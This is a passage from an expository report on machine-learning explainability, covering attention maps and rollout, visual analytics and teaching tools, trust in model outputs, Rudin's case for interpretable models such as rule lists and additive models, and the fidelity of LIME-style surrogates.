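The result for this position is about 1.51. An attention map would show only the fourth column. It would shade "slow" at 0.24 whether its value was −2 or +2, because attention weights have no sign. It would also shade "the" faintly, although "the" contributes nothing.

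### The first attention maps

Researchers introduced attention to improve translation, not to explain it. In earlier neural translation systems, an encoder compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and a decoder wrote the translation from it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that a single vector was too small for long sentences. Their model keeps one vector for each source word and computes a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word it writes. A small network, trained with the rest of the model, scores each source word, and a softmax turns the scores into weights.

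On English-to-French test sentences, the model with attention scored 26.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 17.8 for a similar model without attention. Supporters of attention maps can therefore say that the maps show a part of the network that improves its translations.

Bahdanau and colleagues then drew the weights as a grid, with the English words along one side, the French words along the other, and cells shaded from black for a weight of 0 to white for a weight of 1. They called the grid an intuitive way to inspect which source words the model had matched to each word of the translation. Most of the bright cells lay along the diagonal, because English and French mostly use the same word order. The bright cells left the diagonal where the order differs, as in "European Economic Area", where the model matched "zone" with "Area" and then moved back through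 "Economic" and "European". When it translated "the man" as "l'homme", it gave weight to both English words while writing "l'", which makes sense because the French word for "the" depends on the noun that follows.

*Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) notes that the 2014 paper used the word "attention" only three times and "alignment" more than 20 times. Alignment is an old problem in translation, and anyone who knows both languages can check a grid themselves. Translation is an unusually favourable case because no dictionary lists which words of a film review, or which patches of a scan, ought to count.

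The evidence was also limited to four grids. Bahdanau and colleagues picked three of them at random from short test sentences without unknown words, and judged the grids by whether they agreed with intuition. Such agreement is evidence of what this report calls plausibility. Even in this simple model, the vector for a source word carried information about the rest of the sentence, especially the neighbouring words, so a bright cell did not refer to one word alone.

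### Why a transformer has no single attention map

The translation model produced one grid for each sentence, whereas a transformer produces one for every head in every layer. BERT, a widely studied language model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads. For a sentence of 20 tokens, each head has 20 × 20 weights, for a total of 57,600.

Choosing a layer is difficult because attention mixes the words' vectors, so after the first layer the vector at the position of "slow" already contains information from other words. A high weight on that position in the tenth layer applies to this mixture, even though the map still labels it "slow".

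The network also has a route that bypasses attention, which a map of the attention weights does not show. A residual connection adds each position's old vector to the result of the attention step, so information can stay at its position however the head distributes its weights.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a small transformer with six layers and eight heads per layer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular because it agrees with "key". The model was right 96 per cent of the time, but in the examples they displayed, its attention weights above the third layer were almost uniform. A user who looked at the last layer would have seen every word shaded about equally.

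### Turning many maps into one

The simplest method averages the last layer's attention weights over its heads and displays the row for the position the classifier uses for its prediction. Many classifiers add an extra token to the input for this purpose. The method is easy to compute, but it ignores the residual connections and the way earlier layers mix information between positions.

**Attention rollout**, one of two methods that Abnar and Zuidema introduced, traces attention weights back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer, averages the result with the identity matrix to account for the residual connection, and multiplies the matrices of all the layers together. The identity matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it represents each token keeping its own information.

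Take a network with two tokens and two layers. In the first layer, the weights are (0.9, 0.1) for the first token and (0.4, 0.6) for the second. In the second layer, they are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). Averaging with the identity matrix gives

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05\\0.20&0.80\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.60&0.40\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying the second layer by the first gives

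$$A_2A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.65&0.35\\0.39&0.61\end{pmatrix}$$

For the first token, the last layer alone gives the second token a weight of 0.8, while rollout gives it 0.35. Rollout adds the two routes by which information from the second input token can reach the first position. The information can move across in the first layer and stay there, which contributes 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, or stay in place and move across in the second layer, which contributes 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32. The two maps would lead a user to opposite conclusions about which token mattered more.

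Part of the fall comes from the mixing. Multiplying the original weights without the identity matrix gives 0.50, because by the second layer the second position already holds much of the first token. The rest comes from assuming that the residual connection and the attention step each supply half of the new vector. If the residual connection supplied 80 per cent, the figure would be 0.16. Rollout does not measure the residual connection's actual share in the network.

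**Attention flow**, Abnar and Zuidema's other method, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from an input token to a later position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. In the same example, at most 0.05 can flow from the second token along the first path and 0.40 along the second, for a total of 0.45. The total for the first token is 0.80. The two totals add up to more than 1 because the method computes each separately, so they are not shares.

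Abnar and Zuidema compared the resulting maps with two other measures of importance. For the first, they replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The second used gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The table gives the maps' average rank correlation with each measure for the last layer, where 1 means that the two rank the words in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

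| Map | Verb task, compared with word replacement | Verb task, compared with gradients | Sentiment task, compared with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

On the verb task, with 2,000 sentences, both methods clearly beat the last layer. But the unprocessed weights of the first layer scored 0.69 against word replacement, almost as high as rollout through all six layers. On the sentiment task, with 100 sentences and a smaller version of BERT, none of the maps agreed much with the gradients. That result matters more for the film-review classifier, since labelling reviews is a sentiment task and the verb task has an unusually clear right answer. The comparison also relies on replacing words and checking how the output changes, which is close to what LIME does, so supporters who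 present attention as an alternative to perturbations still need perturbations to show that one attention map is better than another.

Abnar and Zuidema themselves advise caution because both methods simplify what the network does. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) takes the same position, treating rollout as a description of how information would spread through attention, not of how the network's vectors actually change.

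Flow also requires a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by four for rollout and by 16 for flow. *AtMan* describes flow as too slow for large language models. Both methods also need adjusting for models that generate text, in which each token can take information only from itself and earlier tokens. Without this adjustment, the first tokens get extra weight simply because more positions can take information from them.

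### Adding gradients

Rollout produces the same map whichever label the user asks about, so for a photograph of a dog and a cat, the same map explains both "dog" and "cat". Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) set out to correct this in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. They also objected that rollout uses only the queries and keys, and leaves out the values and the rest of the network. Rollout cannot separate contributions for a label from contributions against it, so two effects that cancel out in the network can add up to a bright patch on the map.

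Their method starts with a score of 1 for the chosen label and works backwards. At each layer, it divides the score among the numbers that fed into that layer, so that the total stays the same. This gives every attention weight a share, called its relevance. The method also computes the gradient of each attention weight, which is how much the label's score would rise if that weight rose slightly. For each layer, it then calculates

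$$\bar{A}=I+\operatorname{mean}_h\bigl[(\nabla A_h\odot R_h)^{+}\bigr]$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\nabla A_h$ holds the gradients for head $h$, and $R_h$ holds the relevances. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries, and the plus sign means replacing negative products with zero. The method multiplies the results for all layers together, as rollout does.

Suppose two heads both give "slow" an attention weight of 0.5, and both weights have a relevance of 0.5. For the label "negative", the gradients are +0.4 in one head and −0.6 in the other. Multiplying relevance by gradient gives +0.2 and −0.3. The method replaces the negative product with 0 and averages the two, which gives 0.1. An ordinary average would count both heads equally, although more weight on "slow" in the second head would make the label less likely.

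Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on an image classifier. They deleted pixels from 50,000 photographs, starting with either the most or the least important, and tracked the classifier's average accuracy. If a map is right, accuracy should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. On another 4,276 photographs, they checked how well each map matched the outline of the object. All figures are percentages.

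| Map | Accuracy, most important pixels deleted first (lower is better) | Accuracy, least important pixels deleted first (higher is better) | Pixels correctly assigned to object or background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 24.0 | 45.6 | 67.8 |
| Attention rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 73.5 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.0 | 54.2 | 79.7 |

The new maps did best on every measure, though only slightly better than rollout when the least important pixels were deleted first. A faithful map can score badly on outlines, shown in the last column. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow, like the one Ribeiro and colleagues built, a faithful map would highlight the snow instead of the wolf. The same problem affects a further test on film reviews, in which the new maps agreed best with passages people had marked as reasons for the label. Agreement with people measures plausibility, and only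 the deletion tests give direct evidence of what the classifier used.

Applying the new weighting to the last layer alone gave 78.3 per cent on the outlines, so most of the improvement came from the gradients and relevances rather than from combining the layers. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) extended the approach to models that combine text with images and to models with a separate encoder and decoder.

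These results are awkward for supporters of attention maps. The original attraction was that the maps showed numbers the network had used, with nothing added, but the maps that do best in tests depend on a second calculation that runs backwards through the whole network. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of visual explanations, concludes that an unprocessed attention map is "not automatically an explanation". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* still uses rollout in its experiments because rollout stays closest to the network's own weights, but accepts that this method cannot distinguish between labels.

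### Tools for developers who look for faults

Visual analytics tools let developers move between attention maps for different heads, layers and inputs, and test ideas about what they find. A developer who suspects a fault can also rerun the model, change the training data or remove a head, so a misleading map wastes some time but need not lead to a bad decision.

BertViz, which Jesse Vig released in 2019, helps developers see what each attention head does with a sentence. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes its three views. The first draws lines between words, with thicker lines for larger weights, and can reveal a head that links verbs to their subjects. The second shows all the heads in a grid. The third shows the individual numbers in the queries and keys that produce a weight. Vig supported the tool with worked examples rather than a user test. Mondal and Jagtap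 report that people still widely use attention for debugging, despite the dispute over whether it explains outputs.

A pattern in one sentence may be an accident, so *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lets a developer check whether a head behaves the same way across many inputs. It places the queries and keys from about 200 sentences on one scatter plot for each head. After some rescaling, a query and a key that match well usually land close together, so the shape of the plot shows what the head does. For example, in some of BERT's heads the points form a spiral, which turned out to mean that each word gives most of its weight to a neighbouring word.

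The tool also revealed that many heads in GPT-2, an early text-writing model from OpenAI, put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. Yeh and colleagues let users hide that token, after which the tool rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. This is useful to a developer who knows about it, but it can greatly change the displayed weights. If the first token has a weight of 0.90 and another has 0.05, hiding the first raises the other to 0.50.

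Before building AttentionViz, Yeh and colleagues interviewed five machine-learning researchers about what they needed. Four of the five wanted to find irregular behaviour, and one hoped to notice when a model reached the right answer by using the wrong part of the input, as Ribeiro and colleagues had hoped LIME would help people do. Four experts, two of them from the first group, later commented on the finished tool. They liked seeing all the heads at once, but some worried that it was overwhelming. One pointed out that squeezing long vectors into a flat picture distorts distances, and asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The interviews collected opinions and ideas for experiments, but did not measure whether the experts could find a planted fault or how often they would see a fault where there was none. AttentionViz also leaves out the values, so it shows where information could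 come from but not what the information is.

*Dodrio* (2021) describes a tool that compares attention heads with a sentence's grammar and meaning. For grammar, it finds the word that each word attends to most and checks whether the two are grammatically related, as a verb and its object are. For meaning, it checks whether the words that receive the most attention also carry the most sentiment or matter most to the prediction. It then draws each head as a circle, redder if it follows meaning, bluer if it follows grammar, and larger if it scores higher on a measure of importance. A developer can quickly see which of the 144 heads to open first.

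In one example, a head in BERT gave a high weight to "film" when processing "it" in a review, and "it" did refer to the film. This is weak evidence that the model understood the reference, because a user who can search 144 heads has a good chance of finding one that fits almost any expectation. To show that the head matters, one would have to change it and see whether the output changes. *Dodrio* supports its tool only with case studies. It notes that few researchers had tested how effective such tools were, and lists a user study as future work.

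Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a similar tool for models that write text, described in *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models*. They too relied on case studies, three in all, and did not test the tool on users. In an English-to-Chinese translation model, they found that only a few heads mattered much, and that some of these matched source words with their translations, much like the grids of 2014. In another case, they examined names that a summarising model had made up, and found that gradient-based scores were spread more widely over the input for these names than for real ones. The useful clue came from these scores rather than from the attention maps that the tool shows beside them.

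### Tools for students

An attention display can help a student who wants to know how transformers work in general, even if it does not show why the network gave a particular answer. It has to show the calculation correctly and leave the student able to explain it.

Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2 in a web browser. Users type a sentence, follow the tokens through the layers, open individual attention heads and see the probabilities for the next word. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) report more than 490,000 users in *Transformer Explainer*, and their evaluation is the most careful of any tool described here. In an early study with 145 people, 74 per cent preferred the tool to a blog post. The researchers then added step-by-step guidance and ran a second study to compare what people learned.

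Cho and colleagues recruited people online who wanted to learn about text-writing AI but knew little about it. Each person was randomly assigned to study the tool, a blog post or a video for up to 45 minutes. Everyone then took the same seven-question quiz without access to the material. The final sample was 90 people. Those who had used the tool answered 73.3 per cent of the questions correctly, or about five out of seven, and did significantly better than both other groups. On the two questions about attention, their lead was smaller and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

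The researchers excluded 38 of the original 128 participants for reasons such as failing simple questions about their material or spending too little time on it. They did this after assigning people to groups, so they may have removed more careless or discouraged learners from one group than from another. The quiz also came straight after the lesson, so it is weak evidence of what people remembered later.

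People who watched the video rated their own understanding about as highly as people who used the tool, but scored worse on the quiz. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth story can create an illusion of understanding. Anyone who evaluates an explanation by asking users whether they understood it risks mistaking that illusion for understanding.

*ViT-Explainer* (Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026) does a similar job for transformers that classify images. Students can select a patch of a photograph and see how much weight it gives to every other patch, in any head of any layer. Six computer-science students, five of whom already knew about transformers, explored the tool for about 20 minutes and then filled in questionnaires. They gave it an average of 90.42 out of 100 on a standard usability scale and rated the workload at 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 7. Five said it helped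 them understand attention between patches. The study did not include a quiz, so it did not measure how much they learned.

The researchers divided each image into nine patches, instead of the more usual 196, to make the weights readable. With the extra classification token, each head has 100 weights, which fit on a screen. But the coarse grid makes the network more likely to confuse similar categories, such as breeds of dog, and Hernandez and colleagues warn that its attention may also behave differently. Students can accept that simplification, but a doctor could not, because the display would be explaining a different system from the one that read the scan.

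### People who must act on one output

A radiologist with one scan, or a loan officer with one application, needs to know whether to accept the output. They cannot repair the network and have no time to browse hundreds of heads. They usually see a single map laid over the text or image, for which someone else has already chosen the layer, the heads and the method of combining them. In the two-token example, that choice alone changed the figure for the second token from 0.8 to 0.35.

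Unlike a study with medical experts, the tests of these tools did not ask anyone to accept or overrule an output. AttentionViz's experts commented on a research tool, Transformer Explainer's users took a quiz on how the technology works, and ViT-Explainer's students rated their experience. Good results from developers and students therefore cannot be assumed to hold for people who make decisions.

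*The Role of Interactive Visualization in Fostering Trust in AI* (Beauxis-Aussalet, Behrisch and colleagues, 2021), written by visualisation specialists, defends visualisation as essential to human control over AI. Interactive displays let people inspect, adjust and correct a model. But the paper warns that a display that explains only part of a model, or only single decisions, might encourage people to see what they already believe or to trust the model without good reason. This warning applies to attention maps, which explain only part of a model. The paper adds that trust also depends on factors outside the display, such as past experience and who is accountable for mistakes, and that people need to reconsider their trust as the system and its data change.

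van den Elzen, Andrienko and colleagues (2023), in *The Flow of Trust*, identify another gap. Visual analytics tools let people explore a model, but give them no way to record which outputs they trust or distrust, and why. The judgement stays in the user's head, and neither the system nor its developers can act on it. Van den Elzen and colleagues also cite a survey of papers on human-centred machine learning, in which only 10 per cent evaluated whether users found the model trustworthy and 6 per cent whether they found its explanations trustworthy.

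The main example comes from European air traffic. Developers had trained a neural network to delay flights so that no part of the airspace became overcrowded. To explain it, they fitted a surrogate made of decision trees up to 35 levels deep, too complex for anyone to follow. The aviation experts could explore the explanations on screen, but found them too long and could not make sense of the features. They still did not know why the network had delayed one flight and not another, and decided they could not adopt it. They gave their objections in speech and writing, with no convenient way to mark doubtful flights on the display, and their comments were too general for the developers to use.

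Van den Elzen and colleagues propose that people at every stage, from collecting the data to using the output, should be able to mark what they distrust and pass that information on. They imagine a factory worker who removes products that a model has flagged as faulty. When several flagged products turn out to be fine, the worker moves a slider towards "no trust". Once the trust level falls below a set threshold, the system sends the misclassified products to the developer, who finds that the model performs poorly on that type of product and adds more examples of it to the training data.

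Van den Elzen and colleagues proposed this as a plan for research and did not build or test such a system. It works best where people soon learn whether the model was right. The factory worker can check by looking at the product, but a radiologist may wait months for a diagnosis, and until then the slider would record only how convincing the map had looked. A record of trust in each output would still be valuable once the outcomes were known, because researchers could check whether people had trusted the right outputs more than the wrong ones.

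## The case for using models people can read instead

Surrogates and attention maps add a display to the target model without replacing it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when a mistake could take away someone's freedom or harm their health, developers should replace the target with a model people can read directly. Rudin is a computer scientist who has worked on prediction models for medicine, criminal justice and energy supply. By a black box she means a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow, or one that its owner keeps secret. A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from what the model does.

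### Why a surrogate must be wrong somewhere

A surrogate that always matched its target would make the target unnecessary, so a surrogate that people use alongside a target must differ from it on some inputs. Rudin adds that a surrogate that agrees with its target 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent. Users who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them, and so cannot trust the target either.

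This argument proves less about single cases than it seems to. A user who has the outputs of both the surrogate and the target model can check whether they agree on the case at hand, and ignore the explanation if they do not. A local surrogate can also match the target model exactly on one case without being able to replace it. For example, SHAP's numbers for one patient always add up to the target model's output for that patient, but they cannot be used to calculate its output for the next patient.

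Rudin's objection is harder to answer when a surrogate matches a model's outputs for different reasons, as could happen with the film reviews. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal record correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce the scores of a program that doesn't take race as an input.

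She also gives practical reasons for avoiding black boxes. COMPAS does not take into account the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know that they have to consider it themselves. It also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of defendants will have at least one error in their file. A surrogate would not reveal the error, because it would explain the output that COMPAS produced from the mistyped information.

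### Rule lists, scoring systems and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Rudin gives this one, which a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida, to predict arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
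3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of training cases misclassified}}{\text{number of training cases}}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point. Checking every possible list would take too long, so CORELS skips whole groups of lists once it proves they contain nothing better. It solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

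*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared such lists with COMPAS on ProPublica's data, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest. Across ten test sets, the rule lists were right for an average of 66.5 per cent of people and COMPAS for 66.0 per cent. The standard deviation was just under two percentage points for both, so neither was clearly more accurate. Both wrongly predicted arrest much more often for black people than for white people, although the rules do not mention race. A readable model can still be unfair, but a defence lawyer can see which rules produce the difference.

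The comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS is not one. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. The tie does show that the courts gained no accuracy by paying for a secret program with 130 inputs. To support the wider claim, Rudin cites other studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as readable ones.

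A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. In one that Rudin helped to develop, a person gets one point for at least two prior arrests and one for being 18 to 24 on release, and loses one for being 40 or older. Two other items concern their arrest record. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and no other points scores 2, which means a 73.1 per cent risk of arrest within three years. The same record gives 50.0 per cent at age 30 and 26.9 per cent at age 45. A judge who knows something the system leaves out can see how much each item counts and adjust accordingly.

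Additive models allow more detail. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) describes them as combinations of single-feature models called shape functions:

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_M(x_M)$$

Each $f$ is a curve that a user can plot. Suppose a diabetes model has a constant of −1.0, and a patient's glucose level adds 0.9 while her age subtracts 0.3. Her score is −0.4, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 40 per cent. This list of contributions looks like one from SHAP, but it is the model's own calculation.

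Like a linear surrogate, a sum of single-feature curves cannot represent interactions between features. To reproduce the sickness score from the discussion of SHAP, the model would need an extra term of −8 for having both symptoms (5 + 5 − 8 = 2). The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), the best-known recent additive model, can include terms for pairs of features, and users view these terms as contour plots. It learns its single-feature curves from many small decision trees.

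These models are not always easy to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and contours in EBMs and similar models are often too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. Restricting the effect of each pair of features to a simple bell-like shape gave accuracy comparable to that of standard additive models on six data sets, and close to that of models with unrestricted pairs.

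*No silver bullet* describes a different problem with rule lists, which is that the explanation a person reads off can contain conditions that make no difference. A 30-year-old woman with five prior offences reaches the third rule above because the first two do not apply. Someone might tell her that her age, sex and record led to the prediction, but anyone with more than three prior offences gets the same prediction, whatever their age or sex. That is easy to work out with three rules and much harder with 30. *No silver bullet* recommends having software compute the shortest correct explanation, even for readable models.

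### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity. She makes this claim mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns people can understand, such as age or income. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Her team gained much more by reading the models and correcting the problems they noticed in the data.

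She also has a theoretical reason. When data are limited, many different models fit them almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large enough, it probably includes a simple model. She suspects that it is often large, but does not prove it.

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are as accurate as XGBoost and random forests, two popular methods that combine many decision trees.

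In a larger comparison, EBMs matched random forests but not XGBoost. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 methods on 51 carefully chosen data sets and calculated how much lower the best method's error was than each model's on each data set. After tuning, the average gap was 15.0 per cent for EBMs, 15.9 for random forests, 9.4 for XGBoost, 7.8 for CatBoost (another method that combines trees) and 31.4 for linear models.

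There are large differences between tasks that the average does not show. The table gives results for tuned models. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better. For the last two rows, lower is better.

| Task | Measure | EBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed loan payments | AUC | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| German credit risk | AUC | 0.782 | 0.795 |
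| Diabetes | AUC | 0.839 | 0.834 |
| Airline customer satisfaction | AUC | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| Diamond prices | Typical error, dollars | 614 | 521 |
| Noise from a wing section | Typical error, decibels | 1.96 | 1.33 |

The differences are tiny or favour the EBM on credit and diabetes, the kind of decision Rudin has in mind. They are large on diamonds and wing noise, where the outcome follows closely from the measurements. This is roughly what we would expect from the Rashomon argument, because many models can be about equally good when human outcomes are noisy. Percentages can also exaggerate a gap. On the airline data, CatBoost's error is nearly two-thirds lower than the EBM's, although both models rank almost every pair of customers correctly.

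The best black boxes have improved since then. The leaders are now networks that train on many tables in advance and need little or no further training for a new one. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a figure of 4.8 per cent for the top model on the same 51 data sets. *TabAbax* (2026) reports TabArena's standings in October 2026, in which two versions of the EBM have figures of 16.4 and 16.9 per cent on the tasks of predicting a number. Some researchers are trying to use the new methods for readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which uses a pretrained network to produce the curves of an additive model.

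Choosing a readable model also takes work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods with one another on 216 data sets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting numbers. For yes/no predictions, no method was reliably ahead, and the characteristics of the data did not predict which would do best. So a developer who tries one readable classifier and finds it inaccurate has not shown that a black box is necessary.

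None of these benchmarks tests the benefit Rudin observed in New York, where a model people could read helped its developers find faults in the data. TabArena keeps each data set fixed and leaves out cases where conditions change after training, so its scores don't reflect this benefit.

### Language and images

Rudin accepts that deep networks brought large gains on images, and she proposes building readability into them. In one design, the network compares parts of a photograph with typical parts of its training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were made from. People can read the final sum, but not the layers that produce the similarity scores.

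For language tasks such as translating a contract or writing a program, no rule list or scoring system can replace a large network, and no other readable model comes close. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says the same of many scientific problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if nobody can read it.

That argument assumes that a model's test results will hold up in practice. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which identified the type of machine on some images. The network could easily fail in a hospital with different equipment. But she also writes that either a readable model or an explanation of the black box would have exposed the problem. If so, explanations of black boxes are useful for finding faults, at least where no readable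 model exists.

### People who have no say in the choice

A defendant cannot choose which program the court uses, and the seller has little reason to offer a readable one. Rudin points out that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if an equally good model were public. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that people need to know the rationale for a decision to challenge it. For many of them, an imperfect explanation may be all they can get. ProPublica's journalists were outsiders too, and fitting a simple model to the scores was one of the few checks they could make.

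An explanation from the model's operator is hard to check. *The Bouncer Problem* (2019) shows how an operator could build a misleading surrogate that always agrees with the decision it is meant to explain. It also cites work in which researchers made surrogates that looked fairer than the black boxes they imitated. People could catch the deception only by comparing explanations for several cases, and a rejected applicant usually has only one.

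Rudin proposes regulating black boxes. European data-protection law may entitle people to an explanation, but she notes that it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well. Regulators would then have to decide whether scores as close as 0.865 and 0.867 count as equal. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Buyers would then decide for themselves whether to use the black box, and a court could have seen how COMPAS compared with a three-rule model before paying for it.

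### What counts as an explanation

Much of this dispute is about facts that researchers can measure, such as how much less accurate a readable model is, how often a surrogate's outputs differ from the target's, and whether people decide better with an explanation. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025), for example, cites an experiment in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately with heat maps.

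Experiments cannot settle whether a simplified account of a model should be called an "explanation". Rudin would call it a summary of the model's predictions. Hatherley and colleagues reply that scientists learn from idealised models that are false, and that people rely on human experts whose stated reasons often do not match how they reached their judgement. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, also argues that people can often assess a decision without a full account of the system's inner logic, if the explanation resembles the reasons people give for their actions and helps them track the system's behaviour.

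*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) applies Rudin's objection to readable models too, arguing that they are also simplifications, though of the world rather than of another model. The comparison is only partly right. A scoring system may be wrong about who will be arrested, but its readers know exactly how it reached the score. A surrogate adds a second possible error, because it may misrepresent a model that may itself be wrong about the world.

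How much the second error matters depends on what the person wants to do. Suppose a surrogate uses race to predict the outputs of a bail program that uses only age and criminal record. A researcher could still use the surrogate to forecast how many people the program will mark as high-risk next month. A defendant could not use it to challenge his score, because changing the race in his file would make no difference, whereas correcting his date of birth might.

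## Does a surrogate report what the model does?

A surrogate can mislead even when no correlation in the data distorts it, as a two-word review shows. Suppose the film-review classifier gives "not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive, "not" alone 0.4, "bad" alone 0.1 and an empty text 0.5. The table compares these outputs with those of two linear surrogates. Surrogate A weights all four texts equally, while surrogate B gives the empty text almost no weight because it is the furthest from the original.

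| Words present | Target's output | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| "not" only | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "bad" only | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

Surrogate A's explanation assigns +0.3 to "not" and 0 to "bad". The surrogate accounts for 36 per cent of the variance in the target's outputs. This share, R², is a common measure of fidelity. A score of 100 per cent is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than giving every text the same output. Surrogate B's explanation assigns +0.7 to "not" and +0.4 to "bad".

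A user who saw A would conclude that "bad" made no difference, and a user who saw B would conclude that it counted in the film's favour. In the classifier, "bad" lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1 when it stands alone and raises it from 0.4 to 0.8 when it follows "not". A averages the two effects, and B reports only the second. SHAP gives the same numbers as A because it also averages over the orders in which the words could be added.

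B matches the target almost perfectly on the three texts that count in its fit. But B has three adjustable numbers (a constant and two weights), which could match any three outputs. On the fourth text, B gives a probability of −0.3, which is impossible.

### Interactions and vanishing features

As with "not good" and the sickness score, one number per part is not enough here. A surrogate would match all four outputs if it used a constant of 0.5, −0.1 for "not", −0.4 for "bad" and an extra +0.8 when both appear. But a review with 20 different words has 190 pairs of words, and a list that long is no longer easy to read.

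*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the weights that LIME produces with many perturbations, and finds them meaningful when the model being explained is linear or a simple decision tree. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that LIME can still go wrong on a linear model when the data are a table of numbers.

For tables, LIME divides the range of each feature into bins, usually four. The surrogate does not see a perturbed patient's age, only whether it falls in the same bin as the real patient's. Garreau and von Luxburg analysed a slightly simplified version of LIME on a linear target, in which feature $j$ has slope $a_j$. With many perturbations, their formula for the feature's weight in the explanation amounts to

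$$\beta_j = a_j\,\bigl(\bar{x}_j^{\,\text{in}}-\bar{x}_j^{\,\text{out}}\bigr)$$

where $\bar{x}_j^{\,\text{in}}$ is the feature's average value among perturbations inside the bin and $\bar{x}_j^{\,\text{out}}$ its average among those outside, both with LIME's proximity weights. The good news is that a feature the target ignores has a slope of zero and so gets a weight of zero. The bad news is that a feature the target uses can also get zero, if the two averages happen to be equal. Suppose a patient is 45, her bin runs from 40 to 50, and the target's risk score rises by one point for every year of age. If the perturbed patients inside the bin are 45 on average, and half of those outside are 30 and half are 60, both averages are 45. LIME would report that age does not matter.

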